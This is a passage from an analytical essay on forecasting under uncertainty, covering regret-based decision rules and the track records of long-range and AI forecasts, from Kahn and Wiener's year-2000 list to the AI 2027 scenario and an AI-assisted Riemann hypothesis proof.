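A further objection is that analysts who refuse to state probabilities use them anyway. If slow progress is twice as likely as steady progress, an official who picks C to minimise regret is acting as though explosive progress had at least a 29% chance. Counting futures can also hide a probability. The safety valve failed in about 2% of the sampled futures, but that doesn't mean it had a 2% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the range of each input and sampled evenly across it. Even the ratio of nearly ten depends on how many futures they sampled from the region where the policy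 fails. The combined probability of 19% is a better figure to publish, since sampling that region more heavily would leave it roughly unchanged.

Publishing the threshold is the best reply to this objection, because it reveals the hidden probability. It also makes the method compatible with ordinary decision theory. In any future, a policy's payoff and its regret add to the best available payoff, so the policy with the lowest expected regret always has the highest expected payoff. With the probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that policy is B, and its expected regret is 2.1. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that expected regret also measures the value of perfect information. The ministry should therefore pay up to 2.1 to learn which future is coming before it has to choose.

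A threshold can't settle every dispute. If one official puts the chance of explosive progress at 15% and another at 60%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the 29% threshold, and the ministry still has to decide whom to believe.

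## How long-range and AI forecasts have fared

If one official puts the chance of explosive progress at 15% and another at 60%, the ministry could check whose earlier forecasts were more accurate. Very few people have kept the records needed to do this for forecasts of ten years or more. The records for AI are better, but they cover only a few years, all before AGI.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

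Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Some are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation in 2000 to include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By then Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion but could do nothing else, so a lenient judge and a strict one would disagree about whether the forecast came true.

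Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their record harder to judge. Being right half the time shows overconfidence in someone who claimed to be 90% sure, but not in someone who claimed to be 50% sure. Few exercises included a simple rule for comparison, which is needed to tell skill from an easy question. For example, a 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3% too high. Comparing it with a simple rule suggests skill, because continuing the growth rate of the early 1970s would have given about 6.6 billion.

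Forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in the most prominent forecasting exercises ever went back to check the forecasts.

### Predictions for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, the strategist who borrowed the word "scenario" from film, published a list of 100 technical innovations "very likely" by 2000 in a 1967 book with Anthony Wiener. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale and judged about 45% accurate. Satellite broadcasts to homes and the business use of computers did best, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

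Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list of forecast innovations. It is not quite clear what they meant, but they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five, which is a range of 17% to 83%. They must therefore have given each innovation on the main list a probability above 83%.

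About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this to sustained trends in computing, such as Moore's law, that forecasters could follow. This is encouraging for extrapolating AI progress over the next few years, but the list consisted almost entirely of inventions. Forecasting that businesses would use computers everywhere was much easier than forecasting how this would affect wages or politics, which is the kind of question people ask about AGI.

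Trends can also mislead. The programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists and found that Ray Kurzweil, who relied heavily on exponential curves, was right about 7% of the time. Kurzweil's admirers put the figure at 86%, citing the same list of predictions, so scores depend heavily on who does the marking. In 2001, Kurzweil expected that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. It was then rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide, largely because poorer countries were catching up by preventing early deaths, which could not continue indefinitely.

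### Political forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on long-range forecasting is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes in national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts.

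They scored forecasts with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Question | Years ahead | Rule that nothing changes | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
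| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists showed clear skill at forecasting 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance to events that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists on borders forecast no better than other educated people, and forecasts about borders lost accuracy about two and a half times as fast as nuclear forecasts.

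So some forecasting skill can last 25 years, but the test was easy. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history". There were also only four specialists in 1988, and eleven on nuclear weapons in 1997. Three countries account for every nuclear success. The study shows that long-range forecasting can sometimes work, but not that it would work for AI after AGI, which few people would call slow-moving.

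### AI forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50%. Progress also beat the forecasts in the follow-up contest for 2023, and experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did.

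A much larger test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been resolved. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
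|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four events were independent, the full set of results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That overstates the experts' advantage, because the same advances in language models drove all four events, so anyone who underestimated those advances would have missed all four. Across all the resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

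The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. An analyst who responded to the AI results by forecasting faster progress in every technology would have done even worse on these questions.

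Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers helped a lot, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which favour such rules. Even so, the results give little support for using elaborate judgement where a good trend line exists.

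### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, *Wave 2* of the LEAP expert panel asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. Each of these seven mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. The median answer of the 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Their answers for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

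On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that two groups confirmed it the next day. The proof came about 14 months after the survey closed.

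The optimists gave the event an 81% chance and the least optimistic quarter gave it 30%, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Someone who had trusted the most and least optimistic quarters equally should therefore raise the optimists' share of that trust from 50% to 73%. The forecasts for 2030 separate the two groups better, by a ratio of at least five to one, because the most optimistic quarter gave at least 50% and the least optimistic gave 10% or less.

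That is useful evidence, but it comes from a single event, and events with a 10% chance do happen. The optimists' reasons were also less accurate than their probabilities. Many cited a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Instead, a different company's model proved the Riemann hypothesis, though Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper on Navier–Stokes the same day. The pessimists had pointed to the slow historical rate of solutions, but that rate reflected the work of human mathematicians, not AI.

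Whether a forecast comes true can also depend on how it defines success. Some pessimists had argued that success by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and award. That objection was about the award, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute behind the prize has not decided whether to give it to Alpöge. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, but their question required an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The proof probably would not count, because Alpöge chose the approach to it.

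### How the AI scenarios held up

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026, building each on the one before. Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* later judged that the scenario got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. They credited it with predicting models that reason in written steps, the use of more computing power when models answer, broad chip export controls, and $100 million training runs.

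These are impressive hits, especially the export controls, which depended on a political decision. But a list of hits doesn't give a success rate, and Kurzweil's two scores show how much that can matter. Some of the scenario's misses were large. It predicted that AI would match human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a strong human level in November 2022. It also predicted that propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into largely separate political territories by 2026, which greatly overstated the change. Like Kahn and Wiener, Kokotajlo predicted the technology better than its effects on society.

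*AI 2027* contains more numbers, so it is easier to grade. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85% on the SWE-bench Verified test by mid-2025. The best models scored about 75% that August and 81% in November.

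The scenario was published 23 months before March 2027, when its fictional company has a superhuman programmer. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 23 months would become about 35, and the company would reach that point in about March 2028. The writers' own median dates were later than the story's, so this is less of a failure than it seems.

Outside evidence for 2026 is closer to the scenario, in which AI doubles the pace of its developer's algorithmic progress by the end of that year. METR's estimates for Anthropic in October 2026 imply that AI made progress there about 1.7 times as fast. That figure is very uncertain, and it covers all improvement in the models, not only algorithmic progress. The comparison therefore supports the broad claim that AI would be noticeably speeding up AI research by now, but it can't show whether the scenario's timing is right to within a few months.

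### Timing, direction and missing mechanisms

These misses are not all of one kind, and they call for different repairs.

| Error | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | *AI 2027* expected 85% on a programming test months too early | A wider range of dates |
| Direction | Von Foerster's population curve kept accelerating after real growth had begun to slow | A scenario in which the trend reverses |
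| Missing mechanism | Pessimists about the Millennium problems relied on the record of human mathematicians | A different model |

When a forecast gets the timing wrong, it has often left out a mechanism. Minerva did well on the MATH benchmark partly because Google had trained it on scientific text and had it write out its working. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier models' scores would have left out both. Minerva's score alone would have made it look as though the same process of improvement had merely sped up.

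Errors of timing are usually the least serious for the ministry. A plan for what follows AGI may still be sound if AGI arrives in 2031 instead of 2028, but a plan that assumes wages will fall may do harm if they rise, whenever AGI arrives.

### Whether outcomes fell inside the ranges

A bound faces a stricter test than a probabilistic forecast. A single outcome beyond a ceiling shows that the ceiling or one of its assumptions was wrong, whereas a forecast that gives an event a 10% chance can be sound even if the event happens, since such events should happen one time in ten.

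By this test, the MATH forecasts did very badly. Many forecasters treated 20% as close to a ceiling, but the result was about 50%. Sarma and colleagues note that actual performance on such benchmarks fell in the far right tail of the predicted distributions. Ceilings based on recent data have also proved too low, including the ten-hour limit on AI's time horizon in one of titotal's illustrative curves.

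The LEAP experts' range of 30% to 81% covers the middle half of their probabilities, so it measures how much they disagreed. It doesn't bound the outcome, because the event either happens or doesn't.

Even a perfect record must be long to be convincing. A forecaster whose ranges miss the result 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of being right 20 times out of 20, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Collecting 20 results from consecutive 25-year forecasts would take 500 years. Forecasters can make many forecasts at once, but a single surprise can then make most of them wrong, as happened with the tournament's AI questions.

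### Why success before AGI is weak evidence

Suppose two forecasters each gave ten AI milestones an 80% chance, a third gave each milestone 40%, and all ten happened. The first two should get far more trust than the third. If the milestones were independent, the evidence would favour them by about a thousand to one (2^10). But one of the two expects AGI to make workers richer, and the other expects wages to collapse. Because they gave the milestones the same probabilities, their record doesn't favour either view, however long it gets.

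In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. Accuracy on the questions about 2024 does not yet show which group to believe.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. That could reflect good judgement, or it could mean that superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts, know one another's opinions.

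Good forecasters may even do worse than others when something unprecedented happens. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the non-specialists put it at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if war had broken out in that time, the specialists would have had a worse average score on their 10- and 25-year forecasts, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for everyone else. People who correctly expect things to stay normal build excellent records in normal times, but those records don't show how they would have judged a break with the past.

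Track records deserve some weight. Forecasters who favour using them argue that giving past success no weight implies certainty that a sudden change has made it uninformative. This argument is good when the forecast depends on something that AGI would not change. Someone who has accurately predicted how quickly power companies build plants may be worth consulting about the first years after AGI, when people would still be building many of them. A record of predicting benchmark scores helps estimate when AGI might arrive, and so P(AGI), but provides little evidence about P(Y given AGI).

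Fields where AI has already overtaken people offer a somewhat better test. AI has solved hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September 2026, so forecasters could now predict how many mathematicians universities will employ in 2030, or how those mathematicians will spend their time. These forecasts would cover a period after machines became better at the work, but only for one small profession in an economy that people still run, where salaries, students and universities depend on everyone else's jobs continuing much as before.
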